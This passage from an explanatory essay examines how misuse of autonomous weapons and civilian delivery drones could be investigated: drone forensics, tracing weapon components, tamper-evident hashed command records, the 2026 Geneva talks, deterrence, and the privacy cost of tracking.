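Investigators can also examine recovered drones, since armies lose many of them. Flight logs, altitude data, pictures and video may show what a drone did, and its hardware may reveal its capabilities. For example, a drone with no means of receiving commands must have operated by itself. Kallenborn thinks the absence of a specialised AI chip would be strong evidence that a drone was not autonomous. That seems too confident, since he also says that a simple autonomous weapon takes only basic programming skills and that hobbyists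 have built autonomous paintball turrets.

Kallenborn wants to combine forensic clues with other evidence, such as intercepted orders, military doctrine and public statements, because forensics alone may not be enough. Investigators may have reference copies of the software for a popular civilian drone but lack them for a military one, which may also encrypt its data or destroy itself.

The civilian fleet would be easier to investigate in some ways. If the police recovered a delivery drone after an attack, they could compare its firmware with the maker's official release. If the two matched, they would examine the drone's mission next. If the drone was running unfamiliar firmware with the maker's valid signature, either somebody at the maker signed it or an intruder got access to the signing key or the build system. The signature would be strong evidence against the maker unless the maker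 could prove a break-in.

Tracing a harmful mission to a person is harder. The drone's log might show when the mission arrived and from which server, but the company controls the server and its records. A dishonest company could delete those records, and even intact ones might show only that somebody had used an employee's password.

### Tracing the parts

Kallenborn cites Conflict Armament Research, a British organisation that documents weapons in war zones, as an example of hardware forensics. Its investigators photograph a weapon's components, record the markings, and ask each manufacturer who bought the batch the component came from. They then ask each buyer the same question until the trail ends or somebody can't account for a sale.

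In 2022 the organisation examined Iranian drones that Russia had used in Ukraine and found parts from more than 70 manufacturers in 13 countries and territories. In early 2024 it documented more than 290 foreign-made electronic components in a North Korean missile that had struck Kharkiv, Ukraine. About three-quarters were linked to companies based in the United States. The investigators could tell from the date markings that the missile had been assembled no earlier than March 2023, less than a year before the strike.

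Unlike an end-use check, where the buyer usually knows that the inspector is coming, this work starts with a weapon that somebody has used, so it can reveal sales that nobody thought suspicious at the time. But it depends on companies answering questions voluntarily, and a sales record can show where a part went but not who ordered an attack. The same would be true of a delivery drone. Its serial number should lead quickly to the first buyer, but investigators may be unable to trace it further if that buyer sold it for cash.

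### Sealed records of weapon use

Software evidence is more convincing if nobody could have edited it after the event. Gubrud and Altmann (2013), in *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention*, proposed a way to ensure this for remotely controlled weapons. They wrote it for the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a group of experts who want limits on military robots. They thought it "virtually impossible" to verify that a weapon's software contained no autonomous option, so they wanted states to prove, when challenged, that a person had ordered a particular attack.

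The state would keep a detailed record of each attack, including what the operator saw, a video of the operator's hands on the controls, the commands, and codes identifying the operator and commander. A device beside the controls would calculate a hash of the record and store the hash with the time of the command. Gubrud and Altmann call this device a "glass box" because outsiders would know exactly how its hardware and software worked. Inspectors from a treaty organisation would periodically collect the hashes.

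A second glass box on the weapon would record when it fired and receive a copy of the hash from the controls. If the controls recorded a command at 14:03:10 and the weapon fired at 14:03:12, the order is consistent with a human command. If the weapon had fired at 14:03:08, that command could not have caused it.

The inspectors would learn almost nothing from the hashes themselves, which suits states that want to keep their tactics secret. If somebody later questioned an attack, the state would hand over the record for that attack, and the inspectors would check it against the hash, which would reveal any alteration. A missing record would also be suspicious, since the inspectors would already hold its hash.

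The scheme can more easily prove that somebody gave a command than that the person made a real decision. An operator who approved every target the computer suggested would leave a complete set of valid records. Gubrud and Altmann, who describe their design as "initial thinking", recognise this problem and would require commanders to have enough information to judge a target without relying on the machine's assessment, but a hash can't show whether a commander judged the target independently.

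Gubrud and Altmann's paper doesn't discuss civilian fleets, and part of the design would transfer badly to them. Firing a missile is a distinct event that a device can detect, while a drone dropping something harmful may record the same event as a drone delivering groceries. The scheme also needs an organisation with the right to inspect every registered machine. States might accept inspections to get the same assurance about their rivals. A delivery company would gain less, although Gubrud and Altmann point out that good records can also refute false accusations.

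Some civilian designs share features with the proposal. In AliDrone, the operator holds signed records and can use them to answer an accusation. UN Regulation 157, which covers automated lane-keeping in cars, requires the car to record when the system takes over and when it hands back control, and to protect the record against manipulation. The record helps investigators decide whether the driver or the software was in charge. But it stays in the car, no outsider holds a hash of it, and it doesn't show why the driver chose the destination.

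### The Geneva decision

Governments have agreed to start drafting international rules on autonomous weapons, but the plan doesn't appear to include verification. On 21 November 2026, the states in the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons gave a group of government experts two years to draw up an instrument. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that the states postponed deciding whether it would be legally binding. Decisions under the convention require consensus, and the United States and Russia opposed a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported such negotiations or were open to them.

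In September, the experts adopted a set of possible elements. An earlier draft, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), would have had each state review its own weapons and investigate its own incidents through "effective internal mechanisms". It encouraged states to share their review practices and provided for no international inspectors. The September version moved further from outside checking. According to Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026), it dropped references to traceability and explainability, which would both help an investigator reconstruct an attack. The experts could still add verification during the next two years, but only with the agreement of states that have just resisted weaker measures.

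The September text describes an autonomous weapon by what a combination of weapons and other technology is "capable of" doing. Aurel Sari's *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026) argues that this could include equipment that isn't itself a weapon, such as a sensor whose data might help to choose a target. Which combinations count may change with the circumstances, so it may be impossible to identify them all in advance. This is another reason to investigate attacks afterwards, as Kallenborn recommends.

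The rules would still not cover most ways of retasking a civilian fleet. Human Rights Watch says the final text covers only international humanitarian law, which applies in armed conflict. The text would not apply to a delivery company that used its drones to spy on a city in peacetime, or to a criminal who flew one into a crowd by remote control.

### Whether the threat of proof prevents harm

Gubrud and Altmann, in *Can an autonomous weapons ban be verified?*, expect after-the-fact proof, combined with routine inspections and national intelligence, to be "a sufficient deterrent". Kallenborn thinks later checks could discourage particularly serious violations and strengthen norms, but would not stop every use of autonomous weapons.

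The record so far supports Kallenborn. In 2021 a UN report alleged that a Turkish-made Kargu-2 drone hunted down retreating soldiers in Libya, possibly without human control. Turkey's head of defence industries denied that anyone had used it that way, and the incident had no obvious consequences for those responsible. Conflict Armament Research has repeatedly shown how foreign parts reach sanctioned weapons programmes, but the parts keep arriving. In both cases the investigators had some evidence but no power to punish anyone.

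Courts and regulators have more power over a company than over a government. Volkswagen's diesel fraud has cost it more than €30 billion, a risk it presumably wouldn't have accepted if it had expected road tests to expose its software. Signed records that investigators routinely check might therefore deter a delivery company more than a larger fine would, but they would do little to deter a government prepared to deny everything.

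Evidence gathered after misuse is most useful when the misuse is small and repeated. If a few of the delivery drones start photographing bedrooms, the police can use the early cases to prevent later ones. An investigation may also identify somebody who turns all 1,000 drones against the city on one afternoon, but it can't reduce the damage. Remote ID could give some warning because receivers pick up its signal during the flight, but that would leave only minutes to act.

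### The privacy cost

Better evidence generally requires more tracking. Remote ID shows anyone nearby where the pilot is standing, and some pilots fear this could lead to harassment or robbery. In 2022 a federal appeals court in Washington rejected a privacy challenge to the US rule, but did not rule out later challenges to how authorities use the data.

Broadcasts from a delivery fleet reduce customers' privacy too. If each of the 20,000 daily trips lasts ten minutes, the drones will broadcast at least 12 million messages a day. Someone with enough receivers could work out which homes get deliveries and how often. If some of the drones set out from a pharmacy, they could also guess who is ill. Replacing the serial number with a temporary one would make it harder to follow one drone from day to day, but wouldn't hide the house where it stopped.

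To address this concern, Liu and colleagues suggested encrypting each position reading with its own one-time key. If a resident complained about a drone at 3.15 pm, the operator would reveal only the readings immediately before and after that time. The auditor could judge the complaint without seeing the rest of the route. They proposed this as a future extension and did not test it.

Sealing the records makes quiet retasking harder to discover, because nobody looks at them until somebody complains. An auditor who could read every route might notice that a few drones kept circling the same house. But that auditor could also track every customer, and Liu and colleagues warn that a dishonest employee might sell the data.
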